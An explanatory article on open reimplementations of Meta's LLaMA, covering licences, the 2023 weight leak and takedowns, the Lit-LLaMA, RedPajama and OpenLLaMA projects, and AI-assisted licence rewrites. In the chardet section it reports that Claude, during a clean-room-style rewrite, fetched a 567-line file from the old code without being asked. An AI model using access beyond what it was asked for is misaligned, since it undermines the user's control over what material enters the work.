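# Open reimplementations of large language models: licences, research access and safety oversight

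## What is released with a language model, and how LLaMA came to be copied

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training such a program takes a great deal of computing, so fairly few companies and institutes do it, and each decides how much of the result to release. Some keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it, while others let people download it under terms that exclude certain users or uses.

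Outsiders who find those terms too narrow have often made their own version of a published model, called a reimplementation, and released it under a freer licence. A reimplementation may consist of new code, a rebuilt dataset, newly trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or all three. The best-known case began with LLaMA, a family of models that Meta announced in February 2023. Such copies matter to people who work on AI safety because independent researchers can study the inner workings of a downloadable model, but anyone else can try to remove its protections against misuse.

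### The parts of a release

A developer who has finished training a language model has several separate things to release, and can publish any of them without the others.

| Part | What it is | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture description | The design of the network: its type, the number and width of its layers, how they connect | Write a program with the same structure, which produces gibberish until someone supplies weights |
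| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and runs the model | Run the model, given the weights |
| Tokenizer | The rules that cut text into numbered tokens (words or pieces of words) | Turn text into the numbers the model takes in, and its output back into text |
| Weights | The numbers the model learns in training, also known as parameters | Run the model on one's own machine, copy it, and alter it by further training |
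| Training code | The program that adjusts the weights | Repeat the training or try a variant, given data and enough computers |
| Training data | The text the model learns from | Check what the model has seen, or train another model on the same text |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved at intervals during training | Trace when an ability or a bias appears, or restart training from the middle |

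Some of these parts are much harder to replace than others. The architecture of the largest LLaMA can be described in a paragraph, and a competent programmer can work from that. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer (the standard design for language models) with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and three named modifications taken from earlier models. To produce the weights, Touvron and colleagues trained the model on 2,048 data-centre graphics processors for about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. Copying the finished weights is easy. At the usual two bytes each, the 65 billion weights take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

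Most of the computing goes into pretraining. The program reads a stretch of text, predicts each next token, and adjusts its weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The two larger LLaMA models were each pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. If asked a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour, for instance on instructions paired with good answers. It takes a small fraction of the computing that pretraining does and doesn't require the original data. Someone who has the weights can therefore change the model's behaviour, even if they could not have built the model themselves.

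With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and outsiders can only send text and read the output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of the licence or what else the developer withholds. A fully open model includes the weights, training data, training code and usually intermediate checkpoints.

Companies and journalists often call all downloadable models "open source". White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) object to this in *The Model Openness Framework*. They argue that "open" has been used to mean two things, and they distinguish completeness, which depends on the parts the developer publishes, from openness, which depends on the licence for each part. Their framework lists 17 parts and sorts releases into three classes. An "Open Model" needs the architecture, the final weights and documentation such as a technical report. "Open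 Tooling" adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, and "Open Science" adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting known as the Columbia Convening, covers much the same parts but aims only to describe them, and treats the ranked classes as a normative layer on top of that description.

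White and colleagues give a release no class if any required part carries a restriction on use, however much else the developer published. They therefore count GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI under the Apache 2.0 licence, as open, but not BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, because its licence restricts what users may do. This test is stricter than the one many people in the field apply, but it makes clear what "open" covers.

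The licences fall into a few families. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows almost any use and requires little beyond keeping the copyright notices. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a derivative work to put it under the same licence. A use-restricted licence forbids listed uses or users of a published model. Lawyers wrote the permissive and copyleft licences for software, and White and colleagues argue that they fit only the code, since weights are data and belong under an open-data licence. Developers put Apache 2.0 on weights anyway, and White and colleagues call the consequences an untested legal grey area.

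A rewrite of a model's code is easy to confuse with a retrained model because both tend to carry the original's name. A programmer who rewrites the inference code and loads the original weights has the original model. Its outputs should match apart from rounding, and any terms that cover the weights still apply. Retraining produces different weights and so a different model, which may score about as well on tests but answer a given question differently. If the retraining follows the original's published recipe, the result is a reproduction.

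### LLaMA's release, leak and takedowns

In early 2023 the strongest language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, were closed and ran on their owners' machines. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta's announcement of 24 February, presented four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, as a remedy for researchers who lacked the computing to train or run large models. People outside Meta had good reason to want the weights, because the models performed well for their size. Touvron and colleagues had trained them on far more text than was customary for models that small, reasoning that a smaller model trained for longer needs less computing to run. By their own measurements, the 13-billion version ran on a single graphics processor and beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. The largest was competitive with PaLM and Chinchilla.

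Meta did not put them on a public page. It published the parts of LLaMA on three different footings.

Meta released the code in its *LLaMA* repository under version 3 of the GPL, so anyone could read and use it. The repository held a "minimal, hackable and readable example" for loading the models and running inference, but no training code. A company could build on this code, but if it distributed the resulting program, it had to license that program under the GPL too and provide the source code, which many companies will not accept for their own products.

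Meta required people to apply for the weights. It granted access case by case to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, and then emailed them a link to the weights and tokenizer. The licence on these files prohibited commercial use. Meta said this was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* warns that these base models had not been trained on human feedback and so could produce toxic or false text. It advises against building applications on them without further work on the risks. The code and weights were licensed separately, so *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, lists LLaMA under the GPL but adds that the models are for research only.

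Meta described LLaMA's training data but did not release it. Touvron and colleagues list seven sources with their shares: 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; 15% from C4, a cleaned extract of the same archive; 4.5% each from GitHub code, Wikipedia and books; and the rest from scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Together they came to about 4.7 terabytes. For the Common Crawl part, the team removed duplicate lines, discarded pages that weren't in English, filtered out poor text with a simple language model, and then kept only pages that a classifier judged similar to those Wikipedia cites. Every source was publicly available, which the team said made their work "compatible with open-sourcing". But much of the text belonged to third parties, so no single licence from Meta could have covered the whole dataset, and anyone who wanted it had to collect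 and filter the text again from the description.

By the definitions above, LLaMA was at first neither a closed model nor quite an open-weight one. A week after its release, on 3 March 2023, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server for a rights holder to shut down. The same day, someone proposed adding the link to the official instructions in Meta's own code repository. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak, acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness.

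On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to remove uploaded LLaMA weights. Hugging Face posted the request publicly in *Legal issue(s)*, reporting that Meta called the upload an unauthorised distribution amounting to "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". The uploader replied that the files were just a dataset dump and pointed staff to two other LLaMA repositories. Hugging Face complied with Meta's requests.

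On 20 March Meta (2023), through an agent, sent another notice to GitHub, where programmers share code, about llama-dl, a repository with a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. The notice alleged that most of the copies users had made of the repository infringed to the same extent, so GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories. Such a notice is a claimant's assertion, made under penalty of perjury, and no court had examined whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights. The takedowns made the weights harder to find, but they did not remove the copies people had already downloaded, and the torrent continued to circulate.

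The leak set off an argument over whether such research should be open. Fortune (2023) reported that critics worried bad actors could now alter a powerful model freely, while advocates of open research hoped the leak would push developers to build safeguards. In practice, the leak was least useful to people who followed the rules. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. A university or a company with lawyers could not build on a file from 4chan, even though its location was widely known.

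Such users could escape these restrictions by replacing LLaMA, but they had to replace its code, data and weights separately because each had a different legal status. New inference code would free a company from the GPL but leave it with weights it could not use commercially. Only newly trained weights would remove the commercial ban, and training them first required a rebuilt dataset, which would carry none of Meta's terms. Within months, separate projects took on each task: Lit-LLaMA rewrote the code, RedPajama rebuilt the data and OpenLLaMA retrained the weights.

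### From Llama 2 to Muse Spark

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and let businesses as well as researchers use the weights, which removed the restriction that had caused most of the trouble. This time the release included versions fine-tuned for conversation. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. The training text grew from 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Meta released all of these models under a licence it wrote for them, with an acceptable use policy. White and colleagues do not count the Llama 2 licence as open source, because it restricts usage.

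Llama 4 was the last Llama model. According to *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated its training data (Meta denied training on test sets), and the company reorganised its AI laboratories. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026 and was a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that open models would follow, but developers who had built projects on Llama were still uneasy.

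The closed period was short. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model small enough for a personal computer. Meta made it partly by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that its weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which is less restrictive than any licence Meta had used for Llama. On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the model it had kept closed in April. This model is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and the ranking in that title is the company's own. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, the model runs on two high-end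 Apple desktop computers. The original LLaMA repository contained code for running the model but none for changing it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) records that Meta also provided support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Muse Spark Open, so developers can start retraining the weights as soon as they download them.

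## Rewriting a model's code

LLaMA's code took the fewest resources to replace, because a programmer can rewrite it without a supercomputer. Lightning AI, a company that makes software for training neural networks, rewrote it as Lit-LLaMA. Ecosyste.ms' *Lit-LLaMA*, an entry in a catalogue of software projects, dates the repository to 22 March 2023, less than four weeks after Meta's announcement. Lightning AI's *Lit-LLaMA* contains code for pretraining, fine-tuning and inference under Apache 2.0, whereas Meta had published only inference code, under the GPL.

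When Lightning AI announced Lit-LLaMA, it acknowledged that Hugging Face's Transformers library already had a version of LLaMA that was not under the GPL, but thought the library was so large that people would struggle to navigate it. Lightning AI's programmers started from nanoGPT, a compact program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, and fitted the whole model into one file of about 240 lines.

### The design in three formulas

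LLaMA is a decoder-only transformer, so each position in a text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The smallest model, with 6.7 billion weights, turns each token into a vector (a list) of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 blocks. Each block has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector separately. A final layer converts the last vector into a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Touvron and colleagues changed the original transformer in three places, and any rewrite of the code has to reproduce all three changes correctly.

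The first change is RMSNorm, which rescales a vector before each step so that the numbers stay in a steady range from the first block to the last. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, define it as

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(a)}\,g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}$$

where $n$ is the length of the vector and each $g_i$ is a gain that the model learns. With the gains at 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13), and so does (30, 40). The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean from every number. Zhang and Sennrich guessed that this subtraction was unnecessary, and in their tests RMSNorm did about as well while cutting running time by 7% to 64%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists it as the standard choice in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

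SwiGLU changes the feed-forward step. In the older version the program multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several replacements, including

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors number by number. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so $xW$ works as a set of gates on $xV$. Because there are now three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut their inner width to two thirds to keep the number of weights the same. After 524,288 training steps, the error on unseen text (log-perplexity, lower is better) was 1.636, against 1.677 for the older design. He had no explanation for the improvement: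 "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives the attention step information about word order. In that step the model computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, and the dot product of the two determines how much the earlier token counts. RoPE groups the numbers in each vector into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A pair $(a, b)$ at position $m$ becomes

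$$(a\cos m\theta - b\sin m\theta,\;\; a\sin m\theta + b\cos m\theta)$$

*Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) expresses the same operation as multiplication by the complex number $e^{im\theta}$. The rotations of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ combine into $e^{i(m-n)\theta}$, so the tokens' positions affect the result only through the distance between them. Each pair of numbers rotates at its own speed. LLaMA's smallest model has 64 pairs in each of its 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step); the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

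Counting the weights confirms the overall design. The table of token vectors and the final layer have 131 million weights each, and every block has 67 million for attention and 135 million for the feed-forward step. The total is 6.74 billion, matching the 6.7 billion that Touvron and colleagues report.

The LLaMA paper leaves out some details that a working copy needs. RMSNorm code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and Sennrich's code adds it after taking the square root, while LLaMA's adds it before. Two-thirds of four times 4,096 is not a whole number, so LLaMA's code rounds the feed-forward layer's width up to 11,008, a multiple of 256. The paper also doesn't specify which numbers in a vector RoPE pairs up. LLaMA's code pairs adjacent numbers, but *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes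 the other common convention, which pairs each number in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half.

### Testing for numerical equivalence

Lightning AI claims that its program is "numerically equivalent to the original model". A programmer can test this by loading the same weights into both programs, feeding them the same tokens and comparing the output scores. The scores need not match exactly, because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly.

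Lightning AI automated the comparison with a test on a miniature model that has 16 layers and vectors of 32 numbers. The test gives the model random weights, copies them into Meta's program, and runs three random sequences of 64 tokens through both versions. It compares their outputs after the token table, after the first block and at the end, which helps locate a mistake.

Looser checks miss many errors. *Prove It's Right*, a tutorial from the chip company Tenstorrent, describes a small model that its developers converted from one RoPE convention to the other without reordering the weights to match. The converted model loaded without errors, made confident predictions and wrote a fluent opening to a children's story. But its loss (a measure of prediction error) on unseen text was 3.20, compared with 1.88 recorded in the training run. The developers then deliberately introduced errors into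 a correct version to see how much each would raise the loss.

| Deliberate error | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|
| None | 1.84 |
| Keys and values in the wrong order | 7.59 |
| RoPE with the wrong pairing | 3.13 |
| The SwiGLU matrices $W$ and $V$ swapped | 2.27 |
| Two RMSNorm layers swapped | 1.84 |

These figures come from one model with 22 million weights, so other models will give different ones. Comparing the scores directly is a more sensitive test than measuring the loss, and would expose the first three errors at once. The developers eventually trusted their conversion when a separately written program matched it to about one part in 100,000.

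Swapping the RMSNorm layers had no effect because a training fault had left every gain in that model at exactly 1. Lit-LLaMA's miniature test would miss such a swap too, since its random weights leave the gains at 1. Loading Meta's real weights into both programs would reveal it. The test also starts from token numbers, not text, so it would miss a faulty tokenizer, and it doesn't cover the training code.

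Tenstorrent warns that someone who writes a second program by reading the first will repeat its mistakes, and the two will then agree because they share those mistakes. That matters less for Lit-LLaMA, which is supposed to match Meta's program, mistakes included. Even equivalent programs can produce different text. When two tokens have nearly the same score, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything after it may differ.

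### Memory, and who could run the model

A computer needs enough memory to hold all of a model's weights, so the size of each weight largely determines which hardware can run the model. The README gives three memory figures for the smallest model, which roughly equal the number of weights multiplied by the size of each.

| Bytes per weight | 6.7 billion weights | README | Suitable hardware in 2023 |
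|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.8 GB | about 26 GB | A data-centre processor such as Nvidia's A100 |
| 2 | 13.4 GB | about 14 GB | A gaming card with 16 or 24 GB |
| 0.5 | 3.4 GB | about 5 GB | A card with 6 or 8 GB, as in many gaming laptops |

The last row has the largest gap. Half a byte is four bits, which can represent only 16 different values, so a program has to round the weights to fit (quantisation). Lightning AI notes that its program quantises only the large matrices. The table of token vectors stays at two bytes per weight, which brings the total to about 3.6 GB. Storing the keys and values for a full text of 2,048 tokens takes about another 1.1 GB of working memory, which probably accounts for most of the remainder.

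At two bytes per weight, a student with a good gaming computer could run the smallest LLaMA. At half a byte, or four bits, many laptop owners could too, although rounding the weights meant that this version was no longer numerically equivalent to Meta's. Most people still couldn't run the largest model at home, because its 65 billion weights take about 33 GB at half a byte each, and the best gaming cards of the time had 24 GB.

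Lit-LLaMA also made the model easier to change by including scripts for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. According to the README, a single gaming graphics card with about 24 GB of memory was enough to train the smallest model to follow instructions.

### Whether the GPL made a rewrite necessary

The README justifies the project on the grounds that any project using Meta's code "must also be released under GPL", which "taints" other code. This claim is too broad, because copyleft applies only when someone distributes the resulting work. A reader's comment beneath *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes the clause from GPL version 3, which Meta used: "You must license the entire work, as a whole, under this License". A university that modifies the code for its own experiments doesn't have to release anything.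 Nor does a company that runs the modified code on its own servers and sends customers only the output.

Lightning AI's announcement was more careful, referring to projects being redistributed. Its practical concern was also reasonable, because most deep-learning software carries permissive licences and researchers routinely combine pieces of it and publish the result. The GPL was reason enough for a company whose business is distributing such tools to write new code.

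Anyone may write new code for the same model because copyright covers the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. PC Gamer's *This AI open-source cloning software shows the gaping hole in code copyright* traces this rule to *Baker v. Selden*, a US Supreme Court case. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) applies it to programs, so that copyright covers only the implementation. Meta therefore could not use the GPL to control the formulas above, but it could object to someone who copied its source code and changed the variable names.

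The safest way to show that a rewrite is independent is to use a clean room. *Can AI Legally Clone Open Source?* (Russ, 2026) describes how Compaq used one in the 1980s to copy the BIOS, the built-in start-up software of IBM's personal computers. One team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification. Another team, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from the specification.

Lightning AI does not appear to have used a clean room. Its README credits Meta's implementation, and a comment in the code explains that one step changes the number format "because the reference does". Consulting Meta's code was hard to avoid because Lightning AI wanted numerical equivalence and the paper omits details that the code contains. However, a clean room is only a way to prove that nobody copied, and other evidence supports Lit-LLaMA. The programmers began with nanoGPT and adapted their RMSNorm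 and RoPE code from projects under permissive licences. They evidently took facts about the calculation from Meta's program, such as where to add a constant, but copyright doesn't protect those. There is a good case for calling Lit-LLaMA independent, though that is Lightning AI's own description.

### Rewriting code with AI to change its licence

A rewrite used to take so much work that few people would do one just to escape a licence. AI coding tools have greatly reduced that work, and in March 2026 this led to a dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim had released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which is less restrictive than the GPL. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer since 2012, rewrote it in five days with Anthropic's model Claude and published the new version under the MIT licence. According to Corbet, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers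 had "ample exposure" to the old code and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard defends the result with logs and measurements. A plagiarism detector found an average similarity of 0.04% between the new version and the previous one, with a maximum of 1.30%. None of Pilgrim's lines survived. Blanchard concedes that the process only approximated a clean room, because he knew the old code well and Claude had learned it in training. Claude could describe the library's structure from memory, with some errors. It also read some old files during the project, including a 567-line file. It fetched that file without being asked, two days after the main detection code was finished.

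The similarity scores don't settle whether the new chardet is a derivative work. Corbet points out that a translation into another programming language would also score low, yet most people would call it derivative. Blanchard's better evidence is that the new version detects encodings by a different method. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis for requiring the new chardet to carry that licence because, as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material that survived in it. Fontana's opinion is informed, but it isn't a legal ruling. According to Russ, the courts have yet to settle whether a model's output can count as a copy because the model was trained on the original.

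Futurism's *Devious New AI Tool "Clones" Software* describes Malus, a half-satirical service with paying customers that uses AI to produce clean-room clones of open-source projects. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, discusses free versions of seven Adobe programs that a developer reportedly built with Claude, and notes that it is still unclear how much of the code the developer directed himself. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that a project that brings Linux to Apple's computers abandoned the MIT licence for the GPL after spotting what the headline calls "LLM-assisted license laundering". But the GPL will protect against rewriters only if their work counts as derivative.

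Someone who uses a model to rewrite code may also be unable to enforce a licence on the result. The FSFE states that only a natural person can be an author, with the UK and Ireland as exceptions, so a program written mostly by a model may have no copyright. This hardly matters to someone releasing code under permissive terms, but it would undermine an attempt to put AI-written code under copyleft.

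### What new code leaves unchanged

Lit-LLaMA made Meta's LLaMA model easier to run and fine-tune, but it did not lift the ban on commercial use of the weights. Its README describes them as research-only and points readers to OpenLLaMA's Apache-licensed weights instead. New code does not in itself make a model safer or more dangerous, since the model's answers stay the same.

Lightning AI no longer maintains Lit-LLaMA and directs users to its successor, LitGPT, which extends the same approach to more than 20 families of models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The code for each is written from scratch and licensed under Apache 2.0. The company advertises this licence as allowing "unlimited enterprise use", which is true of the code but not necessarily of the weights.

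## Rebuilding the training data and retraining the model

The effort to replace LLaMA's weights began with rebuilding its training data, which Meta had described in about a paragraph per source. In April 2023 Together AI, a company that rents out computing for AI, and several university groups published RedPajama, a dataset they had built from that description. This first version is now known as RedPajama-V1. In *RedPajama, a project to create leading open-source models*, Willison counted 2,084 files totalling 2.67 terabytes. He thought the dataset hugely influential even without a model, because any team that wanted its own LLaMA could now go straight to training.

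### Seven sources

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes rebuilding the data by collecting text from the same seven sources as Meta, which yielded about 1.2 trillion tokens. Touvron and colleagues don't give a token count for each of LLaMA's sources, but one can be calculated from two figures they report: the source's share of the 1.4 trillion training tokens and the number of times the training passed through it. Wikipedia supplied 4.5%, or 63 billion tokens, in 2.45 passes, so it must have held about 26 billion.

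| Source | RedPajama-V1 (billion tokens) | LLaMA, calculated (billion tokens) | What RedPajama did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 878 | 853 | Other snapshots, a newly built classifier |
| C4 | 175 | 198 | Nothing known: C4 is a public dataset |
| GitHub | 59 | 98 | Its own filtering thresholds |
| Scientific papers | 28 | 33 | Similar cleaning of the LaTeX source files |
| Books | 26 | 28 | Later removal of Books3 |
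| Wikipedia | 24 | 26 | A copy from March 2023, not summer 2022 |
| Stack Exchange | 20 | 27 | Posts grouped into questions and answers |
| Total | 1,210 | 1,263 | |

The totals are close. Some of the differences may come from how tokens were counted, since both teams used C4 unchanged but report different figures for it, which different tokenizers would explain. The largest gap is in the GitHub data, where RedPajama has about 40% less code, too big a difference for tokenizers alone to explain.

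### What Meta's description left out

Common Crawl makes up almost three quarters of RedPajama, and it is where Weber and colleagues had to guess the most. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web every month or two. Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA on five snapshots from 2017 to 2020 but did not say which ones. Weber and colleagues took one from each year from 2019 to 2023, so three of their five are newer than any of LLaMA's. They describe each as the first snapshot of its year, although the 2019 one dates from week 30.

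Both teams first cleaned the data with CCNet, a public program. CCNet uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia to score how predictable each page's wording is. It then sorts the pages by score into a head, a middle and a tail, and Weber and colleagues discarded the tail.

Touvron and colleagues described their classifier in only one sentence. They had trained it on pages that Wikipedia cites and pages picked at random. To build a substitute, Weber and colleagues extracted 38 million links from a recent copy of the English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the linked pages and cleaned them with CCNet. They used these pages to train a classifier based on which words a page contains, regardless of their order. They then ran it on the Common Crawl pages and dropped every page that scored below 0.25.

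They picked a cutoff of 0.25 because it brought the Common Crawl portion down to about the size of LLaMA's. But two classifiers trained on different samples could each pass 850 billion tokens and still keep many different pages. Outsiders can't measure the difference because Meta has released neither its classifier nor the pages it kept.

For GitHub, Touvron and colleagues said they filtered files by line length and by the proportion of letters and digits, but gave no thresholds. Weber and colleagues set their own, removing any file with a line of more than 1,000 characters, an average line of more than 100, or less than 25% letters and digits. They also removed files whose extension was not on a list of common programming and markup formats. Both teams kept only projects under an Apache, BSD or MIT licence.

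LLaMA's books came from Project Gutenberg, which offers books that are out of copyright, and from Books3, a large collection with many books still in copyright. RedPajama at first contained both, but Weber and colleagues later removed Books3 because of copyright issues, leaving only a set of Gutenberg books called PG19. Their count of 26 billion tokens for books is so close to LLaMA's that it probably dates from before the removal. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) still found Books3 in the copy of RedPajama they examined for *What's In My Big Data?*. Teams that trained on RedPajama early on therefore probably used books that later teams can't get from it, so even a published dataset may not let anyone repeat the training exactly.

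Elazar and colleagues could examine RedPajama closely because it was public. They found that about half of its 930 million documents had an exact copy elsewhere. Keeping one copy of each would remove about a quarter of the documents. The most common document, a nearly empty template for an entry about a plant name, occurs 214,000 times. LLaMA's own data may have had a similar problem, because CCNet looks for duplicates only within pieces of a single snapshot, so a page that appears unchanged in two snapshots stays in twice. Other developers later published SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama-V1 with the duplicates removed.

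### RedPajama-INCITE and the gap to LLaMA

Weber and colleagues trained models on the rebuilt data to find out how well it matched the original. They used 3,072 graphics processors on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, to train a model with about 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, the same amount that Meta had used for the smallest LLaMA. Together AI announced the model, RedPajama-INCITE 7B, in *RedPajama 7B now available, instruct model outperforms all open 7B models* (2023) and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence with ten checkpoints from the training. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, calls the release of the data code exemplary but notes that the training code is harder to find.

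The model scored lower than LLaMA 7B on HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University, averaging 0.431 over 16 tasks compared with LLaMA's 0.472. With 60% of the training still to go, Together AI had hoped that the remainder would close the gap.

Weber and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is the number format. Summit's Nvidia V100 processors were too old for bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most developers now use for training. The team had to use the older FP16, which is also 16-bit but covers a much narrower range of sizes. Training calculates a small correction for each weight, and in FP16 many of these corrections would round to zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the error by a large factor before calculating the corrections, then divide the corrections by it afterwards. The team did this but still had to lower the learning rate, which controls how far each correction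 moves the weights, to 0.00012, compared with the 0.0003 that Touvron and colleagues had used. The model may therefore have learned less from the same text.

Weber and colleagues also believe that differences in the data contributed significantly to the gap. Meta's description left out so many details that RedPajama almost certainly differs from LLaMA's dataset.

A third difference, which Weber and colleagues don't list among the causes, is architecture. The models use the architecture of Pythia, an older family of models from EleutherAI, rather than LLaMA's, according to Together AI's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023). Together AI wanted to see how much RedPajama improved on the Pile, the dataset EleutherAI had used for Pythia. This was reasonable for comparing datasets, but it makes the comparison with LLaMA harder to interpret. The number format, learning rate,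 data and architecture all differ at once, and Weber and colleagues report no run that changes only one of them.

The model lags furthest behind LLaMA on tasks where the tester compares the probabilities that a model assigns to right and wrong answers. On the four HELM tasks of this kind, LLaMA leads by an average of 9.8 points, which accounts for about 60% of the total gap. Weber and colleagues say the model lags only on such tasks and does about as well as LLaMA where it has to write an answer, but their own table shows LLaMA ahead on ten of the other twelve tasks, with an average lead of 2.2 points across the twelve. It isn't clear why a lower learning rate should hurt one type of task so much more than the other.

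On a second set of tests, EleutherAI's evaluation harness, LLaMA probably leads the RedPajama model by about two points, although the RedPajama table shows them tied at 0.688. The table gives LLaMA a simple accuracy of only 0.525 on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, whereas Touvron and colleagues had reported 0.728. When the OpenLLaMA team ran LLaMA on the same test, they got 0.68 for simple accuracy and 0.52 after adjusting for answer length. The RedPajama table seems to use the adjusted figure for LLaMA and the simple one for the RedPajama model. Replacing LLaMA's 0.525 with 0.68 raises its average to about 0.707.

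### OpenLLaMA and a table with scrambled rows

Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made a closer copy under the name OpenLM Research. According to OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* (2023), the project's GitHub page, they used LLaMA's architecture, context length, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. They trained the first version of their 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens from RedPajama, using Google's TPU v4 chips and their own training program, EasyLM. They released the weights under Apache 2.0 in June 2023. Because the architecture is the same, existing programs written for LLaMA, including Lit-LLaMA, can load these weights.

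Geng and Liu also trained a new tokenizer, although they call the dataset the only difference from the original. The first tokenizer lost line breaks, so in May they fixed it and restarted the training. The replacement merges consecutive spaces into one, which does little harm to ordinary prose, but Python uses the number of spaces at the start of a line to group instructions. OpenLM Research therefore warns that the first version of OpenLLaMA won't work for writing code.

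The model card on Hugging Face, OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*, gives the 7-billion-parameter model a higher average over 21 scores than LLaMA 7B (0.55 against 0.53), but two rows of the table are wrong. The row labelled "ddboolq" should contain scores for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. It contains the scores for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The HellaSwag row contains figures that match nothing in the table on GitHub.

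| Score | Model card: LLaMA 7B | Model card: OpenLLaMA 7B | GitHub: LLaMA 7B | GitHub: OpenLLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The GitHub figures are more credible because Touvron and colleagues reported 76.5% for LLaMA 7B on BoolQ, which is close to the GitHub figure of 0.75 and far from 0.56. With the corrected rows, LLaMA averages 0.546 and OpenLLaMA 0.550.

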